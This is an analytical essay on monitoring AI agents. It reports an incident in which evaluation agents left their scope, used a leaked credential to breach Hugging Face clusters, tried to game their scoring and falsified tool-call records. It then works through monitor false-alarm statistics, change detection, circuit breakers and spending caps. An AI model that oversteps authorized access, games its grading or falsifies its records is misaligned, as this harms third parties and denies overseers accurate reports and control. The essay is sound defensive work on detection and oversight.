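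In the risk formula from Canale's study, four separate signals with a weight of 0.3 each give a combined risk of 0.76, which is above the alert threshold of 0.7. If four tools score the signals separately, each score stays at 0.3. The total also rises only if the signals belong to the same entity, and these agents used many accounts and short-lived machines. Canale's method addresses this problem by spreading risk between linked entities, provided that somebody has recorded the links.

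Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, has matched each stage of the intrusion to detection rules that its customers can already switch on. This suggests that conventional signs were present throughout. But Elastic chose the rules after learning what the stages were, and a rule that fires during an attack is useful only if it rarely fires during normal activity.

The intrusion also shows that a few calls can do serious harm. According to noze, a single stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several of Hugging Face's internal clusters on the evening of July 11, because of an old configuration error. Thousands of failed or minor actions came before it, but using that credential mattered more than most of them combined.

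The agents did less damage than this access allowed. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the evaluation. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agents made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which simulates a change without carrying it out. An alarm triggered only by deleted files or a broken service would not have gone off.

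Hugging Face first tried to analyze the evidence afterward with commercial language models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. An operator who plans to use a language model in an emergency should therefore test beforehand whether it will process such logs.

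A plain text search also missed three quarters of the secrets the agents had stolen. The staff found those after decrypting the agents' traffic, which was already on record. A monitor that searched for readable passwords would have missed them too.

Hugging Face had complete logs but still had to guess the agents' motive. It concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could game it. OpenAI needed to know the motive to prevent a repeat, although Hugging Face could lock the agents out without knowing it.

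Weekends may have slowed both companies. The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends, and July 11 was a Saturday. Neither company blames staffing, and a few dates could easily be a coincidence. Still, Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### A true explanation that proved too little

The responders on June 27 correctly attributed the port sweep to OpenAI's own evaluation, which made an outside intruder unlikely. But they took this to mean the activity was safe, even though they didn't know whether the agents had permission to scan the research network.

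A calculation with invented numbers shows why the source of the scan should have reassured them little. Suppose OpenAI runs 10,000 evaluations, and agents exceed their limits in 2% of them. Half of those 200 runs scan the surrounding network, and so do 1% of the other 9,800 because of a setup mistake. That makes 100 scans from out-of-scope runs and 98 from harmless ones, so any given scan has about an even chance of being a real problem. Learning that a scan came from an evaluation doesn't change those odds, because all 198 scans did.

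The mistake was harder to see at the time because the agents' job was to break into software, so a responder would expect even a normal run to set off security alarms. With tens of thousands of such agents, staff who stopped an evaluation at every alarm might never finish one. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

A written list of permitted targets would have made the decision easier. It might allow an agent to attack one named program inside its sandbox and download packages, and nothing else. A scan of the research network would break that rule whatever its purpose. The responders could compare the alert with the list instead of judging how much hacking is normal in a hacking test.

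In their July 5 response, the staff made a different mistake by treating the problem largely as a security hole. Most of what they did was sensible. They removed the shared password from new runs and restricted the requests that agents could make. But the evaluations that resumed on July 7 still gave impossible tasks to very persistent agents. The agents therefore still had a reason to look for another route to the internet, and they were back on it just after midnight.

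### Would OpenAI's present monitor have caught it?

OpenAI now uses a language model to monitor agents' reasoning and actions. The company claims this monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach is dated from the first theft of data, the page would have come by the early hours of July 10, about nine days before the alert that led OpenAI to act.

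This is plausible, partly because the agents often wrote down exactly what they were doing. One reasoned, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." A monitor would hardly need to interpret that. There were also hundreds of agents by the time of the attack, and catching any one of them would have been enough to trigger the page.

Even the early numbers favored detection. Wijk and colleagues counted 76 agents that had posted on the main message board within six hours of its first message, about two days before the breach. If a monitor had only a 5% chance of flagging each of them, independently, its chance of flagging at least one would be:

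1 − 0.95⁷⁶ ≈ 98%

The real chance could be lower, because most of these agents ran on the same model and copied one another's language, so a monitor that misread one agent might misread all of them.

The claim's main weakness is that OpenAI already knew what had happened. When it searched millions of past runs after the incident, it deliberately improved its monitor's recall for the kinds of behavior involved. OpenAI doesn't expressly say that the monitor now in use was tuned the same way. Either way, it is much easier to catch an incident after studying it than to catch a new one. A fairer test would fix the monitor's settings first, then try it on a mix of ordinary runs and incidents its developers had never seen.

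OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate. Keeping that rate low is hard in ExploitGym, because every agent in it is trying to break into something and will write about doing so. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.5% of 20,000 harmless runs, it would page the staff 100 times. A monitor with that many false alarms would also have gone off before July 10, but the staff might have stopped paying attention by then.

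OpenAI makes a similar claim about auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary tests, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried. All of those runs came from the incident, so the tests measure recall, not how often auto-review would interrupt useful work.

It is also unclear how reliable the records are. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their tool calls. These were small, obvious experiments, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, which matters for any monitor that checks an agent's actions by reading its transcript.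 The agents' written reasoning remained a useful second source, because the agents showed little sign of trying to alter it.

An earlier page would have prevented the breach only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI had an alert on June 27, two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and had correctly identified the source. It now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. That rule would have stopped the June evaluation only if the people on call had not accepted "this is our evaluation" as proof of a false positive.

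## How false alarms trade off against missed runaways

The probability that an alert about an agent is right depends on the monitor's accuracy and on the base rate, the share of all runs that are harmful. People often forget the base rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out what the base rate implies for computer security.

Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day. There are two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so the base rate of intrusion records is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught all of these records would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

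The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose a company has 10,000 agent runs a day, 7 of them harmful, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate.

| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6.3 | 99.9 |
| Not flagged | 0.7 | 9,893.1 |
| Total | 7 | 9,993 |

The company gets about 106 alerts a day, of which 6 are right, so precision is about 6%. In general:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

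Here π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false alarm rate. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 6.5%, but halving the false alarm rate would raise it to about 11%. For half the alerts to be right, the monitor could flag only 6.3 of the 9,993 harmless runs, a false alarm rate of about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,600.

An unflagged run has only about a 1 in 14,000 chance of being harmful, but the company would still miss about five harmful runs a week.

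A detector that works well when failures are common can be nearly useless when they are rare, because most of its alerts will be false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a detector for false success, where an agent reports finishing a task that it hasn't finished. When the detector flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half its alerts were right. Those figures imply that about 7% of the runs were false successes. If a detector had the same recall and false alarm rate but only 7 runs in 10,000 were harmful, about 1% of its alerts would be right.

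### When stopping a run is worth it

Acting on an alert can make sense even if it is probably wrong. Let p be the probability that a run is harmful, C the cost of halting good work, and L the further loss if a bad run continues. Halting the run has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because the operator loses C only if the run was good. Letting it continue has an expected cost of pL. Halting is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which gives the rule:

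stop when p > C / (C + L)

If halting good work costs $200 and letting a bad run continue loses another $5,000, halting is worthwhile when the chance that the run is bad exceeds 200/5,200, or about 4%. The company's alerts are right about 6% of the time, so it should halt every flagged run, even though about 94% of the halts will be mistakes. Those mistakes cost about $20,000 a day, while halting the bad runs saves about $31,500.

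L includes only future losses. Money a loop has already wasted may be evidence that the run is bad, but halting the run won't recover it. The threshold also varies widely with the stakes, as these invented cases show.

| Situation | C | L | Stop if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loop wastes $3 an hour until somebody checks it tomorrow | $200 | $72 | 74% |
| A loop would waste $5,000 | $200 | $5,000 | 4% |
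| An intruder may be copying customer data | $200 | $1,000,000 | 0.02% |
| Halting would destroy $100,000 of work on a long proof | $100,000 | $5,000 | 95% |

An operator who uses one threshold for every kind of alert will make serious mistakes, because a 5% chance of data theft needs a response right away, while the same chance of a slow loop can wait until morning.

The operator can also lower C. If the software can pause a run and resume it without losing work, a mistaken stop might cost $10 in delay and checking. The threshold for the $5,000 loop then falls from 4% to 0.2%. Anthropic uses a similar idea in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks risky tool calls much as Codex's auto-review does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a false alarm usually results in one retry, because the software blocks only that call, tells the agent why and lets it look for another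 way.

Even when a pause causes little disruption, pausing every run isn't justified. Suppose the company makes its monitor more sensitive, which raises recall from 90% to 98% and the false alarm rate from 1% to 10%. About 0.7% of all alerts are now correct, which is above the 0.2% threshold for pausing. But the change adds about 900 false alarms a day and catches only 0.56 more harmful runs. The newly flagged runs have about a 0.06% chance of being harmful, which is below the threshold, so pausing them does more harm than good. The operator has to apply the threshold to each run's own probability, not to the average for all alerts.

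If each harmful run would lose $5,000, the expected loss across all 10,000 runs is $3.50 a run. A check that never missed a harmful run would be worth applying to every run if it cost less than $3.50 a run. Having a language model read a short run costs a cent or two, so the main problem with checking every run is false alarms.

Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules based on waiting times, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting makes sense only if the extra evidence arrives faster than the losses grow.

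### How quickly a monitor can detect a change

Suppose an agent normally makes 20 calls a minute and gets stuck in a loop that makes 40. One minute with 40 calls could be an ordinary burst, but an hour of them probably isn't. A cumulative sum detector, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence minute by minute:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₙ) / p₀(xₙ)))

Here xₙ is the number of calls in minute n, p₀(xₙ) is the probability of that count in normal work, and p₁(xₙ) is its probability after the change. A count that fits the loop better raises the score S, and a count that fits normal work better lowers it. The score never falls below zero, so hours of normal work can't delay the alarm when a loop begins. The detector raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h.

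For a given mean time between false alarms, no other rule has a shorter worst-case average delay, according to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023). This result assumes that the monitor knows both distributions. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) gives the approximate delay when false alarms are rare:

delay ≈ ln γ / D

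γ (gamma) is the mean time between false alarms, here in minutes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the changed distribution from the normal one. It is the average of ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) when the counts really do come from the changed distribution, so it measures how much evidence each minute of the loop adds to the score. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the same theory to a model's written output, explains the formula as a budget. The detector has to collect ln γ units of evidence before it can stop, and it collects D units with each observation.

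For one false alarm in 30 days, γ is 43,200 minutes and ln γ is about 10.67. D depends on how much the counts normally vary. If calls arrive independently at a steady average rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution:

D = 40 ln(40/20) − (40 − 20) ≈ 7.73

delay ≈ 10.67 / 7.73 ≈ 1.4 minutes

Poisson counts with a mean of 20 have a standard deviation of only about 4.5, so 40 calls in a minute would be extraordinary. Agents are burstier than that. A geometric distribution with the same mean has a standard deviation of about 20.5, with many nearly empty minutes and a few very busy ones:

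D = 40 ln((40/41) / (20/21)) + ln(21/41) ≈ 0.295

delay ≈ 10.67 / 0.295 ≈ 36 minutes

The same doubling of traffic therefore takes about 26 times as long to detect. The next table shows how much one minute changes the score in each case.

| Calls in the minute | Change in S, Poisson | Change in S, geometric |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −13.1 | −0.43 |
| 20 | −6.1 | −0.19 |
| 40 | +7.7 | +0.29 |
| 100 | +49.3 | +1.74 |

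An engineer who assumed Poisson counts and set h at 10.67 would expect one false alarm a month. At that setting, a single minute with 45 or more calls is enough to trigger an alarm. If the agent is bursty and its counts are really geometric, about one normal minute in nine has that many calls, so the engineer would get more than 150 false alarms a day.

The formula is an approximation. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that the mean time between false alarms is at least eʰ and gives an upper bound on the delay. For this example, the upper bound is about 2.7 minutes with Poisson counts and 47 minutes with geometric ones.

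Both calculations also assume that each minute's count is independent of the last, but an agent that is busy in one minute will often be busy in the next. In an extreme case, all the minutes in each ten-minute block have the same count, so a whole block provides only as much evidence as one minute. With geometric counts, the expected delay rises from 36 minutes to about 4.7 hours. Real agents probably fall between independence and this extreme, so an operator should measure how long busy periods last before trusting a predicted delay.

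Because the formula uses the logarithm of γ, making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. With independent geometric counts, allowing one false alarm a day gives a delay of about 25 minutes, and allowing one a year gives about 45 minutes. If a company runs 10,000 agents around the clock and each triggers one false alarm every 30 days, its staff will get about 333 a day. Cutting that to one a day for the whole company would lengthen the delay only to about 56 minutes.

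Like a behavioral baseline, a CUSUM detects changes whether or not they are harmful, so Maria's request to check every flaky test would set it off. If a loop doesn't change the call rate, D is zero and a detector that uses only call counts can't reliably find it.

Better evidence can help more than a better statistical rule. Suppose 10% of an agent's calls normally fail, and 60% fail when it is stuck. If the outcomes are independent, each call in the loop provides about 0.75 units of evidence. At 20 calls a minute, the detector could catch the loop after about 18 calls, or just under a minute, with the same one false alarm in 30 days, even if the call rate didn't change.

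### Limiting false alarms for a whole run

At a rate of one false alarm per 30 days, a five-minute run has about a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, and an 88-hour run has about an 11% chance. An operator who wants to protect long runs needs to limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however long it lasts.

Ordinary statistical tests don't limit the overall risk of a false alarm when they are run repeatedly, because each new check is another chance for one. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared tests for detecting changes in systems that use language models to score outputs. A standard rolling z-test raised false alarms in 75% of the unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A test designed for continuous checking did so in 3%.

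Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, applied this kind of test to agents. Their method starts with a verifier, a model that scores the run after each step according to how likely it is to succeed. E-valuator then calculates a ratio from all the scores so far:

Mₜ = probability of these scores if the run will fail / probability of these scores if it will succeed

For a run that will succeed, Mₜ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. The chance that the gambler ever has $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how many games they play. Likewise, a monitor that raises an alarm when Mₜ reaches 1/α wrongly flags at most a share α of successful runs. To limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs, the threshold is 20.

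This guarantee holds only if the monitor knows the true probabilities, and in practice it has to estimate them. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold using past runs that succeeded. They record the highest value Mₜ reached in each run and choose a threshold that few of those values exceed. To have confidence 1 − δ that the false alarm rate is no higher than α, the operator needs at least this many successful runs:

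n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

An operator needs 59 harmless runs to guarantee a 5% false alarm rate with 95% confidence. For the 0.06% rate in the earlier example, the operator needs about 5,000, and someone has to check that each one is harmless. The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the old ones, so a new model or type of task can invalidate it.

In tests on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, Sadhuka and colleagues allowed E-valuator to flag up to 40% of successful runs. It flagged 31% of successful runs and caught 78% of unsuccessful ones. A simple threshold on the verifier's scores, calibrated the same way, flagged 12% and caught 36%. A limit of 40% may be acceptable when an alarm only makes an agent try a question again, but it would be far too high for paging an engineer. The unsuccessful runs in these tests were wrong answers, not runaways or compromises.

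Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) found in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* that a simple threshold could compete with E-valuator. On math problems, the threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than E-valuator did. One version of E-valuator also exceeded its false alarm limit with one of the two models when the limit was 5% or 10%.

Sadhuka and colleagues, by contrast, found that E-valuator stopped bad runs sooner than a simple threshold did. The two studies used different data and measured speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches only obvious failures can look fast. An operator comparing monitors should check the delay and the number of misses together.

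Verifier quality made a clearer difference. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced a specialized verifier with the model's own confidence in its words, recall fell from over 90% to about 50% with false alarms limited to about 30%. A statistical guarantee can limit false alarms even when the verifier is poor, but the monitor will then miss many failures.

### False alarms per call, per run and per alert

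Published error rates often aren't comparable, because one may be measured per tool call and another per run. When Anthropic tested auto mode, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. If mistakes are independent, a run with 26 checked calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false block, and a run with 200 has about a 55% chance. A company with 10,000 runs a day, each with 26 checked calls, would get about 1,000 false blocks a day.

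The 10% figure happens to match a customer report in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto included a blocked call. That share includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it isn't a false alarm rate.

The same checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Its faster first stage alone missed only 6.6% of those actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Anthropic added a slower second stage to remove most of the false alarms, but this also increased misses.

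For whole runs, *AgentForesight* (2026) tested models that watch groups of agents for early signs of failure. Its own specially trained model raised false alarms on 2.4% of safe runs, compared with 43% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 86% for GPT-4.1. Even 2.4% is nearly 40 times the 0.06% needed in the earlier example and would produce about 237 false alarms a day there.

In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor at Uber that processes more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. In a benchmark they built from the company's records, it caught 67% of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. That is a good result, but 260 tasks are too few to show that false alarms are rare enough. A monitor that raises false alarms on 1.1% of harmless tasks would have about a 5% chance of raising none in 260. At Uber's volume, that rate would mean more than 100 false alarms a day.

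| Source | What the monitor looked for | Unit | False alarm rate | Harmful or failed cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unauthorized or dangerous actions | Tool call | 0.4% | 83% of 52 unauthorized actions |
| *AgentForesight* | Failures in groups of agents | Run | 2.4% | Identified the right step in 60% of unsafe runs |
| Sadhuka and colleagues | Wrong answers | Run | 31% | 78% |
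| Li and colleagues | Attacks | Benchmark task | 0 of 260 | 67% of 42 |

Uber's experience also suggests that very low false alarm rates are possible for a narrow problem. A separate check for leaked passwords and keys was right about 206 of 212 credentials from hundreds of thousands of sessions, or at most a few mistakes per 100,000 sessions, well below 0.06%. But a leaked key has a recognizable form, while the tool calls in a runaway may be identical to those in useful work.

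The largest public count of alerts about AI tools comes from Intezer, a company that sells automated alert handling. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reviews about 73,000 such alerts from Intezer's customers. About 15 of them (0.02%) were real attacks, and none came from a customer's own agent. Another 5.8% pointed to genuine risks, such as agents working with their permission checks turned off. The remaining 94% were noise.

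These percentages are shares of alerts, so they measure precision. Fishbein doesn't report how many sessions there were or how many harmful ones triggered no alert, so the false alarm rate and recall are unknown.

Many of the false alarms came from older rules for catching human intruders. *When AI agents look like attackers* describes the same problem in data from Sophos customers, where a coding agent that installs software and tries different ways around a failure can resemble an attacker. Some of these false alarms are easy to fix. In Fishbein's data, a single rule at one customer produced 55% of all critical alerts by flagging a coding agent that was only setting up its working environment.

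### What false alarms do to the people who read them

The cost rule can justify acting on alerts that are right only 6% of the time, but people may not keep doing that. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of workers in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. Axelsson also repeated the old security advice that a burglar should try to get past an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

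In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing center between 2018 and 2022. The center had a nine-person security team and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, some of which software handled automatically. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected with successful attacks, and 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period couldn't be detected from the alerts.

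About half the alerts were benign triggers, where the rule worked correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which draws on interviews with 21 security staff, found that staff distinguish these from alarms with no real event behind them. The two problems need different fixes. If a monitor miscounts an agent's calls, an engineer should correct the monitor, but if Maria's agent really has jumped to 3,000 calls an hour, the monitor needs information about what she asked the agent to do.

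Alahmadi and colleagues also describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target. A new detection tool found the malware and one security team passed the alarm on, but the next team ignored it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had turned that feature off. Many teams turn such features off because they don't trust their alarms enough to let them interrupt the business.

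A recent experiment measured something similar with agents. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in which they approved or rejected an agent's commands. At one point, the software replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

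The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to support making auto mode the default. And unlike an alert, a permission request doesn't suggest that anything is wrong. Still, the drop during longer sessions is what one would expect if people stop reading messages that are nearly always harmless.

This can make a monitor with lower recall the better choice:

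harmful runs stopped = monitor's recall × share of its correct alerts that people act on

If a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs but staff tired of false alarms act on only 17% of its correct alerts, they stop about 15% of the harmful runs. If another monitor catches only 60% but has few false alarms, staff might act on 80% of its correct alerts and stop 48% of the harmful runs. These percentages are invented, but an operator can measure how often staff act on correct alerts by occasionally planting a test alert.

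### The missing measurement

No public study measures both false alarms and missed detections on real runaways. Anthropic's tests of auto mode are probably the closest, because they used real calls and real mistakes, but they looked at single actions that went too far. An agent that repeats a permitted call 3,000 times could pass a check of that kind on every call.

A useful study would cover every run at one or more companies during a fixed period. The researchers would define a runaway and freeze the monitor's settings beforehand. People who couldn't see the monitor's results would then label each run as diligent, runaway, compromised or out of scope. For each runaway, they would also estimate when useful progress stopped, so that the detection delay could be measured from that point. Publishing each run's length, number of calls and type of task would let other operators adjust the error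 rates for their own work.

The false alarm rate would be fairly easy to measure. If harmful runs are rare, the researchers can check the alerts, count the false ones and divide by the total number of runs. Recall is much harder to measure because the misses are among the unflagged runs. In the earlier example, people would have to read about 14,000 unflagged runs to find one miss, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

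The researchers could improve their chances by reading more of the long, expensive or repetitive runs, along with some ordinary ones, and then weighting each group by its size. They would need about 35 harmful runs to measure a recall of 90% to within roughly 10 percentage points. At 7 harmful runs a day, that would take five days of data, or 50,000 runs. OpenAI's internal monitor examined tens of millions of runs in five months, so a large AI company already has enough runs, but somebody would have to label them.

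## Circuit breakers, caps and pauses

An operator can limit the damage from a runaway loop without detecting it. A $50 spending cap ends a loop at about $50 even if no monitor detects it, though it also ends a useful run that would have cost $60. The best-known control of this kind, the circuit breaker, is older than AI agents, and its usual design misses the loops that agents get into.

### How a circuit breaker works

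The name comes from electrical wiring, where a closed circuit lets current flow and an open one stops it. In software, the breaker sits between a program and a service the program depends on. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states:

- **Closed:** The breaker passes every request on and counts recent failures. If the count passes a threshold within a set period, the breaker opens.
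- **Open:** The breaker rejects every request immediately, without sending it to the service, until a timer runs out.
- **Half-open:** The breaker lets a few trial requests through. If enough succeed in a row, it closes and resets its count. If any fails, it opens again and restarts the timer.

Suppose Maria's agents reach the issue tracker through a breaker that opens after five failures in a minute, waits 30 seconds and closes after three successful trials. At 14:00 the tracker's database crashes.

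| Time | Event | State afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:40 | A fifth search fails | Open |
| 14:00:41 to 14:01:09 | The breaker rejects 12 searches | Open |
| 14:01:10 | The timer runs out and a trial search fails | Open |
| 14:01:40 | The timer runs out again and a trial search succeeds | Half-open |
| 14:01:45 | Two more trial searches succeed | Closed |

The breaker prevented a flood of requests to the tracker while it recovered, and nobody had to intervene. Microsoft also recommends a manual override for services whose recovery time is hard to predict.

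A breaker that counts errors won't stop a loop whose calls all succeed. If an agent searches the tracker 3,000 times and gets an answer each time, the failure count stays at zero. The GetOnStack agents, which kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days, would never have tripped such a breaker. The breaker can also miss a loop in which every call fails, if the failures are spread out. If it trips after five failures within a minute, an agent that retries an expired token once a minute will never trip it.

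An open breaker doesn't stop the agent. The agent receives each rejection as an error and calls the model again to choose its next step, which costs money. If a broken tracker used to take 30 seconds to time out and the breaker now rejects searches instantly, an agent that keeps trying may make more model calls per minute than before.

An operator can fix this by placing a breaker on the agent's model calls and changing what it counts. For example, the breaker could open when the agent has made 600 calls without finishing a test. After a review, it could allow 20 more calls and close only if they produce a finished test. Each run needs its own breaker, or one stuck agent will block all the others.

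### Rate limits and retry budgets

A rate limit restricts how fast an agent can make calls but not how many it makes in total. A limit of 60 calls a minute still allows 86,400 a day, and a loop slower than that would never reach it. The same limit would have slowed the accounting agent that spent about $50,000 in under an hour. At $3.30 a call, it would have held spending to about $12,000 an hour, so staff would have had about four times as long to notice before the agent spent the same amount.

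A retry budget limits how many times a run can repeat failed requests. Without a shared budget, retries can multiply across layers. Suppose the agent tries a failing search three times, the software it uses to reach the tracker tries each of those requests three times, and a network gateway does the same. The tracker then receives 27 requests for one search. A budget of 20 retries for the whole run would cut this off if every layer counted against it. Like an ordinary breaker, a retry budget doesn't catch repeated calls that succeed.

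### Caps that cover a whole run

Hard caps limit totals, and each kind has its own gap.

| Cap | What it limits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Model calls by one agent | Work by sub-agents, unusually expensive steps |
| Time | How long a run continues | Fast spending, or many agents working at once |
| Sub-agents | How far a run can multiply | One agent in a loop |
| Spending | Charges that the operator's software counts | Other bills, and harm that costs little |

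A step cap is a fairly good substitute for a spending cap when one agent works alone. *TurnCost* (2026) found that the number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a coding run's cost, while the size of tool results accounted for 4%. But later steps usually cost more because an agent resends its conversation at every step, so doubling a step cap can more than double the maximum bill.

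Sub-agents make a spending cap harder to enforce. Suppose a run has $10 left and five sub-agents check the balance at the same moment. Each sees $10 and makes a $4 call, so together they spend $20. Khan (2026) reproduced this kind of race in *Token Budgets*, and the agents overspent in all 30 trials. They never overspent in 30 trials of each of three other designs, including an ordinary counter that only one sub-agent could update at a time.

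The remedy is to reserve money before each call. The operator's software allows a call only if:

spent + reserved + largest possible cost of the next call ≤ cap

After the call, the software replaces the reservation with the actual cost and releases the rest. This works only if the software doesn't underestimate the largest possible cost. Khan warns that some reasoning models produce hidden tokens that a limit on output doesn't cover, so a call can cost more than the software reserved.

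Cautious estimates tie up money. Khan's default method reserved about four to six times the actual cost. If 20 sub-agents each make a 50-cent call at once, the run may need $40 to $60 available for $10 worth of calls. Counting tokens exactly before each call nearly removed the excess but added roughly one to two seconds to it.

In *Concordat* (2026), an agent that hands work to a sub-agent also transfers part of its budget, so the two can't both spend the same amount. An early version accepted negative transfers, which let an agent increase its own budget. *Agent libOS* (2026) instead counts each call against the budgets of the agent that makes it and every agent above it in the chain. If the outcome of a call is unclear and there is no better measurement, it counts the full amount reserved for that call.

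Splitting the budget among sub-agents limits what a stuck one can waste, but may leave money idle with one that doesn't need it. Charging sub-agents' spending up the chain lets them share what is left, but one could use up the money the others need.

Khan also collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from the public issue trackers of agent projects. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. The collection shows that overruns recur across projects, but not how often, because Khan looked specifically for them.

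### Choosing a cap from past runs

The operator can base a spending cap on the cost of past successful runs. Suppose half of the successful test repairs at Maria's company cost less than $2 and 1 in 100 cost more than $20. A cap of $20, the 99th percentile, would halt 1 in 100 good runs and limit the loss from each bad run to about $20.

The table compares four caps for 10,000 good runs and 10 runaways that would each spend as much as the cap allows. It assumes the logarithms of the good runs' costs follow a bell curve. The last two columns add the runaways' spending to the cost of halting good runs by mistake.

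| Cap | Percentile | Good runs halted | Spent by runaways | Total at $10 per mistaken halt | Total at $200 per mistaken halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 95th | 500 | $100 | $5,100 | $100,100 |
| $20 | 99th | 100 | $200 | $1,200 | $20,200 |
| $43 | 99.9th | 10 | $430 | $530 | $2,430 |
| $80 | 99.99th | 1 | $800 | $810 | $1,000 |

The 99th percentile is too strict a cap here. Runaways are rare, so doubling the cap adds little to their total spending but spares most of the good runs that the lower cap would halt. Of the four caps, the $43 cap costs least if a mistaken halt costs $10, and the $80 cap costs least if a mistaken halt costs $200. If a faulty update sent 1,000 runs into loops, the $10 cap would cost least at $10 per mistaken halt.

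Estimating a high percentile takes a lot of data. By the formula used earlier for E-valuator's threshold, the operator needs 299 successful runs to be 95% confident that a cap set at the highest cost among them will halt no more than 1% of similar successful runs.

A cap can also distort the data used to update it. Suppose the operator resets the cap every month to the 99th percentile of the cost of that month's successful runs. None of those runs could exceed the old cap, so the new one is lower. After 12 settings, the cap would fall from $20 to about $6.60 and would halt 11% of good runs, even though the work hadn't changed. The operator can avoid this by resuming halted runs after a review and including their full cost in the data.

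If harder tasks take longer, most of the mistaken halts will affect them. Suppose 5% of the good runs are hard tasks, and the only good runs the 99th-percentile cap halts are hard ones. The cap then stops one in five of the hard runs, though it stops only 1% of good runs overall. The hard tasks may be the ones the company most wants finished.

Separate caps for each type of task help if there is enough data. For a new task, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* offers a cheaper method based on its eleven-cent trial run. Multiplying the predicted cost by 1.9 gave a budget that covered 90% of the combinations of instructions and reasoning effort it tested. That budget suits an alert better than a hard cap, since the other 10% would exceed it. The effect on a single task's cost can also differ widely from the average. Cutting the instructions to a brief description raised the cost of one of the study's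 five tasks by 115%, about four times the average increase.

### Whether long runs still succeed

Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, gave 100 real software problems to coding agents built on three models, with no limit on turns. Their results let us calculate how many runs succeeded in each quarter when the runs are sorted from shortest to longest. The quarters differ in size because some runs were the same length.

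| Length of run | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 24 of 27 | 20 of 27 | 24 of 29 |
| Second quarter | 22 of 25 | 19 of 24 | 16 of 23 |
| Third quarter | 17 of 23 | 15 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Longest quarter | 12 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

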